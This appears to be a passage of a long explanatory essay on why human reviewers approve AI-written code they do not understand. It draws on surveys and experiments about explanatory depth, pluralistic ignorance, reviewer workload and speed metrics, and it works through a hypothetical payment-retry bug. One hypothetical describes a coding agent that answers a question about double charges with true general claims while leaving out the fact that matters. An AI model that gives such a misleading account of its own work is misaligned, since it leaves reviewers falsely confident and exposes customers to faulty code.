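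The theory's claim that the standard for judging correctness disappears goes a little too far. Nobody can say why the agent moved the key, but a reviewer could still find the fault by comparing the new code with the old code or with the payment provider's rule for repeated requests. Lost intent makes the fault harder to find because there is no author to draw attention to the move by explaining it. It is also harder to find if the old line is deleted from one file and its replacement is added to another.

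Reviewers seem to want more explanation of AI-written code. In the survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), practitioners rated how willing they would be to accept a change without asking for further explanation once it had passed their automated checks. The largest drop for AI-written changes was for refactors, which are rewrites meant to leave the program's behaviour unchanged. For these, 146 people rated the AI-written version lower than the human-written one, and 21 rated it higher. For added tests, 81 rated the AI-written version lower and 39 rated it higher. These gaps probably overstate the effect of AI authorship, because the question about AI-written changes always came second and specifically mentioned a human explanation.

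Similarly, 55.2% of the practitioners surveyed for *Plausible Is Not Enough* said that working through the critical cases themselves would be enough evidence to approve an AI-written change, compared with 28.5% for a human-written one. In the payment code, the critical case is a charge that succeeds but whose reply is lost. The colleague may intend to work through the critical cases and still skip this one because he thinks the key already handles it.

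### Knowing what something does without knowing how

The colleague's mistake resembles what psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they can explain how something works in more detail than they can. Rozenblit and Keil demonstrated the illusion in 2002, and a later paper, *Understanding, fast and shallow*, describes their experiments step by step.

Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of these, they wrote step-by-step explanations in which each step had to cause the next. They then answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again on the same scale.

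In several versions of the experiment, people rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the items than they had before. They overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Other researchers have since found the illusion in both novices and experts.

One explanation is that people confuse knowing what a device does with knowing how its parts make it do that. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker. They want to know which buttons to press, not how short-range radio works. Because the same words cover both kinds of knowledge, people who have one kind can feel that they also have the other.

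This confusion could easily happen with a diff. The colleague knows that an idempotency key is meant to stop the provider charging twice, and he may mistake this for knowing whether the new code prevents it. To find out, he would have to follow one purchase through a failed attempt and a retry, and see which key each request carries. If he tried to explain the sequence aloud, he would have to say where the retry's key comes from, and he would probably either find the fault or realise that he didn't know. Rules that require someone to explain a change before merging it rely on this effect.

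The illusion may not be the same size in code review as in Rozenblit and Keil's study, where participants rated their understanding of everyday objects. A reviewer has the code on the screen, and his judgement of how well he understands it should be more accurate if he traces it. But *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, an essay on how scientists overestimate what they know, suggests that people may feel they know things that they could easily look up or ask an AI about. It also suggests that the illusion could grow when people mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one.

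Suppose the colleague asks the agent how the new code avoids double charges, and it answers that every request carries an idempotency key, which lets the provider recognise repeats. Both claims are true in general, but the answer leaves out the fact that matters. He would probably feel more certain than before, although he already knew everything in the answer.

### Does it help to know that AI wrote the code?

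If polish makes reviewers too trusting, telling them that AI wrote the code might make them more careful. Tang and colleagues found some evidence for this when they told half of their 28 participants that Copilot had written the code. The informed half fixed 57.7% of the bugs on average, compared with 44.6% for the others. They also searched the code more and reported a heavier mental workload. Of the 14 who were not told, 11 said afterwards that they had not realised an AI wrote the code.

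With 14 people in each group, the difference only just reached statistical significance. Tang and colleagues had also asked everyone to check and repair the code, so even the uninformed group had reason to expect faults, whereas someone reviewing an ordinary pull request may not expect any.

A much larger experiment found no such benefit. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 participants to review a set of changes that included a proposed revision. This is a small edit that someone offers in response to a reviewer's comment, and others can accept or reject it with one click. The researchers varied whether the code was simple or complex and whether a label attributed the revision to a person or an AI. They also took account of whether the revision was correct.

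The label had no statistically supported effect on people's decisions, but complexity did. Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was more complex. The researchers found no good evidence that this effect depended on the label.

The two results may differ because the tasks were different. Tang's participants had 20 minutes per program and could run the code, so they could act on a suspicion. Singh's participants were deciding on a single suggestion, and someone who is suspicious but can't follow the code may not decide any better. The smaller study's result may also be partly due to chance. Singh's study provides the stronger evidence on accepting or rejecting code, though judging a single revision is a much smaller decision than approving 600 lines.

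They had predicted that complexity would push people towards shortcuts and ready-made suggestions, because it makes the task more demanding and the answer less certain. Their result fits that prediction. But we can't tell from a decision to accept whether the person wrongly felt sure or knew the code was too hard and accepted it anyway. So the finding is good evidence that complexity makes review worse, but weaker evidence that it creates an illusion of understanding.

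It also suggests that, once the code is in front of the reviewer, a complicated change from a person could be just as easy to approve wrongly as one from an AI. The payment code is hard to judge mainly because the reviewer has to think about two attempts, a lost reply and a key that links them, across nine files, and a label saying that AI wrote it would not make that easier.

Other experiments have found that labels affect people's preferences. *Plausible Is Not Enough* describes one by Huang and colleagues, in which 37 students accepted pull requests slightly less often when the label named a machine as the author. That experiment predates today's language models and concerned an older kind of automatic repair tool.

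Each time participants chose between two AI-written patches, Iannone and colleagues falsely told them that a person had written one of the two, then let them change their minds. Participants switched in 17.2% of cases when told that an AI had written their chosen patch, but in only 6.5% when told that a person had. They did not mention who had written the patches in more than 70% of the explanations they gave afterwards.

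The students accounted for the whole difference. The professionals switched in two of 28 cases under either label, though 14 people are too few to show that professionals in general are indifferent to the label. Since all the patches worked, switching neither avoided nor caused a mistake. The experiment shows that some people prefer code they think a person wrote, but not that they are better at finding faults in code an AI wrote.

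None of these labels tests surface plausibility directly, because they change what people believe about the author but not the code. A direct test would put the same fault in more polished-looking and less polished-looking code and count how often reviewers caught it in each.

### How sure reviewers say they are

In a November 2026 survey by LeadDev, which publishes for software engineering leaders, 26% of respondents said they were very confident they understood AI-written changes as well as human-written ones. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code-review tool, sponsored the survey and benefits if people think human reviewers are struggling.

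The figure measures confidence, so it can't show how many reviewers understand what they approve. Some of the 26% who were very confident may be right about themselves, and others may be mistaken, like the colleague. The rest may still have been fairly confident, but many of them probably have at least some doubt about the AI-written changes they review. If they approve those changes without mentioning that doubt, they are like the payment reviewer, who knew she had not understood something.

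## Why do reviewers not say "I don't understand this"?

Most reviewers who notice that they are lost probably ask for an explanation. Those who approve the change anyway may fear that a question would make them look incompetent, hold up a colleague or sound like criticism. A reviewer who sees others approve without questions may also conclude that she alone is confused and stay quiet. In one experiment, psychologists found that people misread silence this way, but the direct evidence from code review is mostly what developers say about themselves.

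### What a lost reviewer can do

In the seventh file, the payment reviewer cannot see why the code builds the idempotency key there. She could ask in a comment, which would take a minute, but the comment would stay in the project's history under her name. If the answer is obvious, everyone can see that she didn't know it. She could avoid that by asking the submitter privately, but then the next person to read the code would find no record of the question.

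She could put the review off until tomorrow, but the submitter would have to wait. She could hand it to someone who knows payments better, but that would give a busy person more work and show them that she couldn't do it herself. She could also approve the change with a note that she has checked everything except the key. That would be accurate, but if the key turned out to be wrong, she would be on record as having had doubts and let it through.

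The reviewer's firmest choice is to withhold approval until someone explains the key, but that is also the choice most likely to annoy the submitter. Approving without comment has no consequences for her that day. If the key later causes trouble, her approval will look like anyone else's.

### How often confusion ends in approval

Developers described most of these choices to Ebert and colleagues, whose 2021 paper *An Exploratory Study on Confusion in Code Reviews* investigates what happens when people do not understand a change. The researchers surveyed developers in three rounds between November 2017 and March 2018 and received 54 usable responses. They also collected 307 comments expressing confusion from reviews of Android code. From this material they identified 30 reasons for confusion, 14 impacts and 13 ways of coping.

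Confusion during review was common among respondents. About 41% said they felt confused at least half the time, and only 10% said they never did. The researchers found no clear difference between more and less experienced reviewers, but with around fifty people they could have missed a moderate one.

The most common reason for confusion was that nobody had explained why the code was changing, which is the payment reviewer's problem. Of the 507 mentions of a reason, 290 concerned the code, its documentation or the behaviour of the system, and 142 concerned gaps in what the developer knew or understood. The counts suggest that a reviewer's question more often exposes a weakness in the change than a gap in her own knowledge, although some developers may prefer to blame the code.

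Approving a change without understanding it, which the researchers call blind approval, is one of the 14 impacts and accounts for 8 of the 98 mentions. Delay came up 31 times, lower review quality and extra discussion 11 times each, and rejecting the change only four times. One respondent wrote, "Blindly approve the change and hope your coworker knows what they're doing", and called this clearly the worst outcome.

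Blind approval also accounts for one of the 116 mentions of ways to cope, from a respondent who wrote of assuming the best about the change. Asking for information was mentioned 36 times, studying the existing code 28 times, and talking outside the review tool 12 times.

These figures count mentions, so they do not measure the share of approvals that are blind. At most eight of the 54 respondents mentioned blind approval as an impact, but the question was open-ended, and people have an obvious reason not to admit to it. The respondents may also be unusual, because the first round went to thousands of Android developers and got 17 valid responses, and the other two rounds recruited through social media.

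The Android comments cannot fill the gap, because they gave reasons for confusion but no impacts or ways of coping, and a reviewer who approves blindly leaves no comment about it. They show that some people admit confusion in public, even when it is uncomfortable. One wrote, "I'm embarrassed to admit it, but I still don't understand this bug."

### Mistaking silence for understanding

Embarrassment can explain why a reviewer keeps quiet, but not why she assumes that other quiet people understand the change, when they could be just as embarrassed.

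The psychologists Miller and McFarland examined this mistake in 1987. They gave people a text too obscure to follow and told them they could go to the experimenter for help. Some confused participants didn't go and admitted that they were afraid of embarrassment, yet they thought the others hadn't gone because they weren't confused. Miller describes the result in *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023), a review of the research that followed, but gives only the direction of the effect, not its size.

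Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most people in a group privately doubt or fail to understand something, and each wrongly thinks the others don't share the problem. It can affect large groups as well as people in the same room. In an early survey of American college students, most white fraternity members said they had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities, but they wrongly believed most other members objected, and they consistently voted against admission.

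Miller's review describes two ways people who can see each other make this mistake. One is the illusion of transparency, in which people overestimate how much their feelings show. A confused student thinks she looks confused, sees that nobody else does, and concludes that they are following the lecture. In the other, she realises that she is behaving like everyone else but explains their behaviour differently from her own. She can feel her own fear of embarrassment but not theirs, so she assumes they are silent because they understand.

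The illusion of transparency seems less likely to mislead code reviewers. All approvals look the same on the screen, so the payment reviewer has little reason to think hers looks more confused. But she could easily make the other mistake. If a second reviewer has already approved the retry code without comment, she may assume he understood the key, even though she is about to approve the code without understanding it herself.

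A project's history could mislead her too. According to the review, members of a large group judge what the group thinks from its most visible members, who may not be typical. On a project, the visible reviewers are those who write comments, and many of them know the code well. Reviewers who approved changes they didn't understand left only their approvals. A newcomer who reads old pull requests might think her colleagues understand the code more often than they do, and her own silent approvals will mislead the next newcomer.

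This application to code review is an inference, and the two settings differ in important ways. Miller and McFarland's participants all had the same text at the same time. A reviewer often works alone, with no silent group to compare herself with, and the other people involved may understand the change. If the submitter wrote the retry code himself, she would usually be right to think that he knew why he had moved the key, so her failure to ask for an explanation would not be a case of pluralistic ignorance.

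Philosophers disagree about whether it is reasonable to take other people's silence at face value. Bjerring and colleagues argue that it often is, because people's behaviour is normally good evidence of what they think. *The Irrationality of Pluralistic Ignorance* replies that someone who is hiding her own confusion has just learned that silence can be misleading in that situation. She is like a shopper who sees a red table and then reads on the price tag that the shop sometimes uses coloured lights. The table may still be red, but the shopper should stop assuming that it is.

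By the same reasoning, a reviewer who is about to approve code she doesn't understand should not treat an earlier approval as evidence that someone else understood it. She has no proof that the other reviewer didn't understand it either, so she should conclude that she doesn't know whether he or she did.

The paper also distinguishes pluralistic ignorance from a similar case in which people are merely unsure what others think. A reviewer may suspect that her colleagues are lost too and still not want to say so first. Hearing that confusion is common would correct a false belief that everyone else understands, but it would help less if a reviewer already suspects that others are confused and is afraid to speak first.

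### What a question might cost

She fears partly for her reputation. *Interpersonal Conflicts During Code Review* (Wurzel Gonçalves, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2022) summarises several studies of how review affects working relationships. In one, Bosu and colleagues found that the quality of the code affects how reliable, expert and trustworthy reviewers consider its author. These impressions carry over into later work together. In another, Bosu and Carver found that open-source developers with a good reputation get faster feedback and are more likely to have their changes accepted.

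A reviewer therefore has good reason to care what colleagues think of her, since she submits changes too. But these findings are about people judged by the code they write. They don't show that colleagues think less of a reviewer who asks why a line is there, and quite possibly colleagues don't. Even an unfounded fear of their judgment could keep her quiet. That fear is presumably weaker in teams with psychological safety, a shared belief that nobody will be punished for asking.

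She may also worry about how the submitter will react. Egelman and colleagues, who studied negative feelings about code review at Google, found that developers can become frustrated when a reviewer withholds approval for too long or asks for excessive changes. They call this pushback and define it as the perception of unnecessary conflict while a reviewer is blocking a change. By that definition, the submitter's view of her question matters more than her intention, so he may see it as pushback while his change waits, even if she only wants to know about the key.

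However, the 22 developers interviewed by Wurzel Gonçalves, Çalikli and Bacchelli described conflict in review as common and normal, and said that it can lead to improvements if people resolve it constructively. A reviewer who shares this attitude has less reason to avoid a question for fear of starting an argument. These developers may be more comfortable with conflict than most, since they agreed to be interviewed about it.

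A question can also sound like criticism, partly because so many review comments are requests to change something. In *Understanding Code Understandability Improvements in Code Reviews*, Oliveira, Santos and colleagues (2024) read 2,401 review comments on specific lines of code in open-source Java projects and judged that 42% were suggestions for making the code easier to understand. They examined 385 of these suggestions closely and found that reviewers had stated this purpose outright in only 50. For the other 335, the researchers had to infer it from the comment and the code.

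Someone used to comments like these could easily read "Why do we build the key here?" as "Move the key." Such misreadings do happen, since respondents to the survey by Ebert and colleagues mentioned being confused about what a comment's writer meant. But developers accepted 84% of the suggestions that Oliveira and colleagues examined, so they do not usually resist complaints about clarity much.

That might encourage reviewers to present their confusion as a flaw in the code, for instance by asking for a clearer name. This works if the name is the problem. But the payment reviewer has to ask a question without being able to suggest an answer, which is probably the hardest kind to ask.

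Rank could make it even harder for reviewers to admit they don't understand a change, though the evidence comes from far outside software. In an experiment in *Agenda Setting and The Emperor's New Clothes*, participants predicted how members of a group would choose between two designs. They expected people to side publicly with a popular person while privately preferring the other design. They did not expect this difference when the person was anonymous.

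The study measured what participants expected of others, not how people in such groups behave. But it suggests that people can recognise deference when a difference in status is obvious. A junior reviewer may therefore realise that the approvals below a senior engineer's name do not prove much, and still add her own. She would be keeping quiet because of the senior engineer's rank, not because she had misjudged what her colleagues understand.

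*Embarrassment in consumer help-seeking* reports an experiment in which researchers made some participants more accepting of differences in rank and others less accepting. The more accepting group was less willing to seek help. The experiment concerned consumer service, where customers owe the staff very little. A reviewer has to keep working with the person she asks, which might make asking either more embarrassing or less so.

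Some people keep quiet out of consideration. *Culturally responsive research ethics*, a study of medical research at the Thailand-Myanmar border, found that some participants would not ask about unclear information because they did not want to make more work for the staff. One said they would dare to ask the interviewer only when no other participants were there. Developers who take their questions outside the review tool may have a similar reason, although talking in person is often just faster.

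### What changes when AI wrote the code

The respondent who described approving blindly was hoping that a coworker knew what they were doing. That is riskier with an AI-written change, because the coworker may not understand it either.

This means pluralistic ignorance can include the submitter. He doesn't know why the agent moved the key, but he expects the reviewer to notice if it is wrong. She doesn't know either, but she assumes he wouldn't have submitted code he couldn't explain. Each takes the other's actions as a sign of understanding. If she asked him why the key moved, they would both discover the problem, but the team would also see that he had submitted code he didn't understand. A considerate reviewer might not ask because she wants to spare him that.

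Practitioners' reports give some support to the part about the submitter's ignorance. In the survey for *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman and colleagues asked what made it harder to approve an AI-written change. Of the 158 people who described it as harder, 47 mentioned unclear intentions or doubts about whether the submitter understood the code. One wrote that there was "no author intent to appeal to" and that they had to work out anything odd themselves. These respondents described questions that nobody could answer, but they did not say that they kept quiet to spare the submitter embarrassment, so that motive remains a guess.

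The evidence that reviewers ask less about AI-written code is stronger than the evidence about why. In the same survey, 70.9% said they would check complicated logic in human-written changes by requesting clarification from the author. For AI-written changes, 50.0% said they would request it from the person who had prompted the AI. Zhong and colleagues found a similar pattern in GitHub's records, where requests for clarification made up a much smaller share of reviewers' opening comments on AI-written code than on human-written code. Because the two studies have different weaknesses, their agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone.

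Reviewers who ask fewer questions may still check the code in other ways. More respondents said they would run or inspect the tests for an AI-written change (65.0%) than for a human-written one (52.1%), and more said they would rewrite part of the logic themselves (20.5% compared with 11.1%). Rewriting the retry function would probably lead the payment reviewer to the fault, but running the existing tests would not.

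An AI reviewer may add to the pressure. If it has already commented on the pull request that it found no issues, the payment reviewer has to question a confident written verdict as well as break the silence, and she may feel that even the machine has understood what she has not. Managers who promote AI tools could have a similar effect if questions about generated code start to look like resistance to the tools. Both ideas fit the psychology of embarrassment and rank, but they are conjecture. Ebert and colleagues ran their survey before coding agents existed, and Rahman and colleagues compared human and AI authors without asking about AI reviewers or pressure from managers.

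AI authorship could also make doubts easier to express. If a colleague has spent a week writing a function by hand, criticising it may feel like criticising him. He is less invested in a function that an agent wrote in four minutes, and he may be glad that somebody looked at it closely. If the agent opened the pull request on its own initiative, there may be no human author to offend.

### Reviewers say they block AI-written changes more often

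The strongest evidence against the idea that reviewers swallow their doubts about AI-written code comes from another question in the survey by Rahman and colleagues. They described a situation in which one part of a change is probably not wrong, but the reviewer can't verify it in the time available. Respondents chose what they would typically do:

| Typical action | Human-written change | AI-written change |
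|---|---|---|
| Block approval until the doubt is resolved | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Request specific evidence before approving | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| Ask another reviewer | 11.0% | 16.5% |
| Approve and document the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| It varies | about 5% | about 5% |

Blocking more than doubled, and approving with a documented doubt nearly disappeared. Of the people whose two answers the researchers could rank by strictness, 41.4% were stricter with AI-written changes, 46.8% were equally strict and 11.7% were less strict.

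Respondents also said they would stop reviewing and demand more information if they could not confidently reason through complicated logic. About 46% chose this as one of their main reasons to stop for AI-written changes, and 45% for human-written ones. If reviewers behave as they say, many would have stopped at the payment key, whether an AI or a person wrote it.

Yet Yu and colleagues found that the approval rate for AI-written changes rose during the first half of 2025. The two studies cover different people at different times, which could be part of the explanation. But even the same reviewers could truthfully give these answers while approving more changes.

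The table has no row for approving without mentioning the doubt, which is what the payment reviewer did. The five answers cover every respondent, so anyone who usually does this would have had to choose a more respectable answer or say that it varies. The survey therefore cannot show how often reviewers approve code without mentioning their doubts, or whether they do so more often with AI-written code.

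The question also applies only to reviewers who know they are in doubt. The colleague from the earlier example may be sincere when he says he would block an AI-written change if he had an unresolved doubt, but he has no doubt about the retry code because he wrongly thinks he understands it.

Even when reviewers notice their doubts, blocking more often may have little effect on the overall approval rate. Suppose reviewers have an unresolved doubt about 10 of every 100 changes. If they block 43.9% of those instead of 19.4%, they block about four changes instead of two. A small improvement in the other 90 changes, or slightly less careful reading of them, would be enough to raise the approval rate anyway.

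The order and framing of the questions may have exaggerated the difference. Every respondent saw the question about human-written changes first, with the one about AI-written changes on the same page, and knew from the introduction that the survey compared the two. Someone who has just said that she would request evidence from a human author may take the second question as an invitation to be more careful. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that the order could have affected the answers. Nearly half of the respondents were equally strict both times, so the order didn't affect everyone, but the difference of 24.5 percentage points in blocking could shrink considerably if half the respondents saw the questions in the opposite order.

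Blocking a change is also easier in a questionnaire, where no submitter is waiting for an answer, no senior engineer has already approved, and there is no risk of asking a silly question. These pressures might stop a reviewer from asking in practice, so a survey is likely to make people look stricter than they are. That applies to human-written changes too, so it would explain the difference between the two columns only if the pressures are stronger when AI wrote the code. The drop in requests for clarification would fit that explanation, but reviewers could equally have stopped asking because they expected no useful answer.

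## How do workload, speed targets and unclear ownership push reviewers towards approval?

With AI, a team can submit more code than its members have time to read carefully. Reviewers can let the extra changes wait or read them less carefully before approving them, and speed targets discourage waiting. Approving also feels safer when a second reviewer, the submitter or the automated tests may already have caught any problem. At one company where output doubled, the typical reviewer commented on about as many changes as before but approved twice as many without comment. Nobody has measured how many of those approvals were rubber stamps.

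### One team's week

Suppose the online shop has five developers who each submit five changes a week, averaging 100 lines per change. The team has 2,500 lines to review each week. How long this takes depends on how fast people can read code and still find faults. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) bases its advice on software inspection, an older and more formal kind of review, and gives a rate of roughly 100 to 200 lines an hour.

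At 200 lines an hour, the team needs 12.5 hours, or 2.5 hours per developer, which is about 6% of a 40-hour week. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) describes research that found developers ideally want to spend about 7% of their time reviewing code, so this team has a comfortable workload.

Now suppose AI doubles the number of changes. The changes may also get longer. At a company that He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied, the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines while output doubled. If the shop's average change grows in the same proportion, the week looks like this:

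| | Before | Twice as many changes | Twice as many, and longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes per week | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| Average lines per change | 100 | 100 | 174 |
| Lines to review | 2,500 | 5,000 | 8,700 |
| Team's reading time at 200 lines an hour | 12.5 hours | 25 hours | 43.5 hours |
| Reading time per developer | 2.5 hours | 5 hours | 8.7 hours |

In the last column, each developer spends more than a full working day on review every week. If they keep to 2.5 hours, they have to read almost 700 lines an hour. At the careful rate, the payment rewrite alone would take three hours, which is more than its reviewer has for review in the whole week. At the faster rate, she would finish it in about 52 minutes.

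People seem to find far fewer errors when they read code faster. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* cites measurements by Russell, whose inspectors found errors in 3.7% of lines at 150 lines an hour and in 0.8% at 750. In another study it cites, by Basili and Perricone, the rate fell from 1.6% at 50 lines an hour to 0.6% at 200. These comparisons may exaggerate the effect of speed, because people may read simple code faster and simple code has fewer errors.

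Some inspectors read faster than the recommended rate. *Inspection and Test Process Integration Based on Explicit Test Prioritization Strategies* (2013) reports speeds of 550 to 685 lines an hour, partly because the count included blank lines and comments, and partly because checklists sent inspectors to particular parts of the code. At 630 lines an hour, the shop's developers could read all 8,700 lines in about 14 hours. But a team that already read at that speed would have needed only four hours before the increase, so its workload would still have grown three and a half times.

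If the developers keep reading carefully without spending more time on review, they leave 6,200 lines unread every week. After four weeks they would need more than 120 hours to catch up. Eventually they have to submit less code, spend more time on review, or lower the standard for approval.

### Two companies where output outgrew review

Meta's reviewers have far more code to review than they did a year ago. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average change merged by a person contained 105.9% more significant lines of code than a year earlier. Changes per developer per month rose by 51%, and the paper attributes over 80% of the increase to AI agents. Multiplying the two figures suggests that each developer produces about three times as much code, but this is a rough estimate because the first figure excludes changes merged automatically.

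Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, though the paper doesn't report by how much. Some large groups had thousands of reviews pending. So at least part of the overload at Meta resulted in slower reviews. The paper doesn't report whether reviewers also read less carefully.

Meta responded by letting some low-risk changes merge without human review if they pass automatic checks. Its system, RADAR, estimates how likely a change is to cause an incident, uses a language model to review the code, and runs further checks. RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. People later undid these merged changes a third as often as other changes, and the merged changes caused production incidents a fiftieth as often.

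RADAR selects changes that look safe, so those changes should do better than the rest whoever reviews them. The comparison therefore does not show that RADAR reviews as well as a person. The changes left for people are also riskier on average and probably take longer to read, so removing half the changes from human review would save reviewers less than half their time.

He and colleagues give more detail on what overloaded reviewers do, because they had the full review history of one company, which sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 by the end of the study. The company's total grew by a factor of 3.1,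 but the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

AI reviewers took on much of the extra work, covering about 19% of pull requests at first and 84% by the end. The share of pull requests that humans reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share they commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. Silent approvals stayed at about half of all pull requests. The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, but gave roughly twice as many silent approvals as before.

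This would happen if reviewers had a fixed amount of time for careful reading and approved the rest without reading it closely. It could also happen if the AI reviewers had already made the routine comments, leaving people with less to add. The records don't show which explanation is right.

Reviewers did not seem to go easier on AI-written changes. He et al. compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Pull requests the company had labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to a merge or closure. By the end of the study period, about 90% of pull requests carried the label. Reviews therefore seem to have become thinner because of the total amount of code, regardless of whether AI wrote it.

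Accounts that submit changes in bulk, which Bodkin and colleagues analysed separately from ordinary contributors, also combined high volume with light review. Another person reviewed about 50% of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024, but that share later fell below 30%. Many bulk changes are probably routine, so some may not have needed a full review.

### What a revert rate can show

The company's revert rate did not rise as human review became thinner. Engineers would probably have reverted more changes if reviewers had begun to approve many that broke the product straight away, so He and colleagues reasonably conclude that quality did not drop suddenly. Either the comments that human reviewers no longer made had rarely prevented serious faults, or the AI reviewers caught enough of those faults instead.

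However, the company's revert rate is the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change. When output grows quickly, this can be lower than the share of changes that are later undone. Suppose a team merges 100 changes in March and 150 in May, two of which revert changes from March. The team has undone 2% of March's changes, but its revert rate for May is 1.3%.

A steady revert rate can also hide a growing number of failures. If 2% of changes are reverts and output doubles, the team has twice as many failures to deal with each month. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the estimated number of reverts per developer rose by 40% with AI use, although reverts did not rise as a share of changes.

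The double charge might never lead to a revert. Customers may take two weeks to complain, and by then other code will depend on the nine rewritten files. The on-call engineer would probably move the key back with a three-line fix and leave the rest of the change in place, so the team's records would show one more bug fix and no revert.

Bug fixes grew faster than other work at the company. He and colleagues estimate that AI use had raised the number of bug-fix pull requests per developer 2.6 times by April 2026, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. They could not tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones. In the two weeks after an AI-written change merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. This is mildly reassuring, but the comparison would miss later fixes and those made by other people.

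A revert rate also doesn't measure whether anyone understood the code. If the agent had put the key in the right place, the team would have had no reason to revert the change, but neither the submitter nor the reviewer could have explained the payment code.

### How speed targets reward approval

An overloaded reviewer can stay careful by letting changes wait, but then developers cannot finish their work and have to come back to it later. Meta (2022) found that the longer someone's slowest quarter of changes took to review, the less satisfied that person was with the review process. The company therefore set out to reduce Time In Review, the total hours a change spends waiting for a reviewer across all rounds of review.

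Suppose the payment change waits three hours before the reviewer opens it. If she approves it at once, its Time In Review is three hours. If she asks about the key, the clock stops until the submitter answers, then runs again until she returns to the review. If she takes two hours to return, the total is five. Her question can only increase the measured time, even if it prevents a double charge.

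Meta recognised that a speed target might encourage rubber-stamping, so as a safeguard it also tracked Eyeball Time, the total time reviewers spend looking at a change. Eyeball Time should fall if reviewers start approving changes without reading them.

With both measures in place, Meta built tools to speed up review. One sent reviewers a chat message about changes that had waited unusually long. It cut average Time In Review by 7% and the share of changes waiting more than three days by 12%. Meta first tried these reminders on 15 volunteer teams and watched Eyeball Time for side effects, according to DX's *Accelerating Code Reviews With Nudges*. Another tool offered reviewers a new change as soon as they finished one. Review actions per day, such as comments and approvals, rose by 17%. Meta's post gives no results for Eyeball Time, so it is unclear whether the faster reviews were as thorough.

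Eyeball Time would catch a reviewer who approves 600 lines in five seconds, but not the payment reviewer, who read as far as the seventh file and then approved code she did not understand. It can also mislead when changes get longer. If the average change doubles in length and Eyeball Time stays the same, reviewers are spending half as much time per line. A team that uses this safeguard should therefore compare viewing time with the size of the change.

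Output targets can put similar pressure on reviewers. Where managers count merged pull requests per engineer, approving a colleague's change raises the colleague's total, but an hour of careful reading adds nothing to the reviewer's own. He et al. checked whether developers had met their target by splitting work into smaller pieces, and found that pull requests had become larger instead. They did not test whether the target made reviewers more willing to approve.

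### When someone else could check

People often feel less responsible for acting when others could act instead, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. This can affect review when a submitter assigns a change to a whole team. Each member sees the request and can reasonably hope that someone with more time or knowledge will take it.

Meta tested a remedy in an experiment reported in *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023). When authors had assigned only a team, the system named one of its members as a reviewer. In a trial with about 12,500 authors in spring 2023, this reduced Time In Review by 11.6%. The time people spent viewing the changes did not differ significantly.

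The result suggests that part of the delay came from people waiting for each other. Viewing time hardly changed, so there is no sign that naming a reviewer led to more careful reading or to hastier approvals, though the experiment did not measure understanding.

Responsibility can also diffuse after people have started reading, and a second approval can add nothing if it makes both reviewers less careful. Suppose a reviewer who knows she is the only one catches 60% of faults. If a second person reads just as carefully and the two miss faults independently, together they catch 84%. But if each relies on the other and catches only 35%, together they catch about 58%, slightly fewer than one careful reviewer. These percentages are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how much less carefully people review code when someone else is also reviewing it.

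Reviewers can rely on tests in the same way. In the survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, two thirds of the practitioners said they want an AI-written change to pass its automated checks before they start reviewing it. This saves them from reading code that is plainly broken. But once the checks have passed, a reviewer may assume the code is correct and look only at style. If an agent wrote both the code and the tests, both may contain the same misunderstanding.

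Many reviewers are wary of relying on passing checks when AI wrote the code. Respondents found passing checks less reassuring for AI-written refactors than for human-written ones. One respondent now reads AI-generated tests carefully instead of skimming them, because they can make coverage look complete while missing important cases.

An AI reviewer gives people another reason to assume the code has already been checked. At the company with the doubled output, most pull requests carried an AI review by the end. A busy reviewer who sees that the AI found no problems may treat her own approval as a formality. That would fit the growth in silent approvals, but He and colleagues did not interview reviewers about their reasons.

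### Who answers for the change?

Reviewers and authors are more careful when they expect to answer for their decisions. In *Accountability in Code Review*, Alami, Jensen and Ernst (2025) asked 16 software engineers what makes them feel accountable for the quality of their code. The main reasons were personal standards, professional integrity, pride in their code and concern for their reputation.

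The researchers then ran four focus groups of five or six people. Each group spent an hour reviewing code together and another hour on a review by a language model. In the human review, the accountability each author had felt alone became shared by the group. The author answered to the reviewers, who took on some responsibility for the code. Review by the language model disrupted this exchange because, as the researchers write, "one cannot be accountable to an LLM".

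*Engagement in Code Review* (2025), a later study led by Alami, compares accountability between colleagues to a social contract. When engineers dealt with a language model, they answered only to their own professional standards. That may be enough for a conscientious engineer with plenty of time, but nobody else notices if a tired or rushed engineer lets those standards slip.

Both studies looked at AI as a reviewer of code, while in the payment example AI is the author. The problem may still carry over, because an AI author can't be held accountable either. It has no reputation to protect and will not be on call when customers complain. The submitter can take on that accountability by reading the code and answering for it, but only if they accept that as their job. The studies were also small and measured how accountable people felt, so they don't show whether shared accountability reduces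 faults.

Sharing responsibility can even make matters worse. If the whole team is responsible for the payment code, each person may see it as mainly someone else's concern. In the focus groups, everyone looked at the code together and could see who was taking part, but reviewers of an ordinary pull request mostly work alone and at different times.

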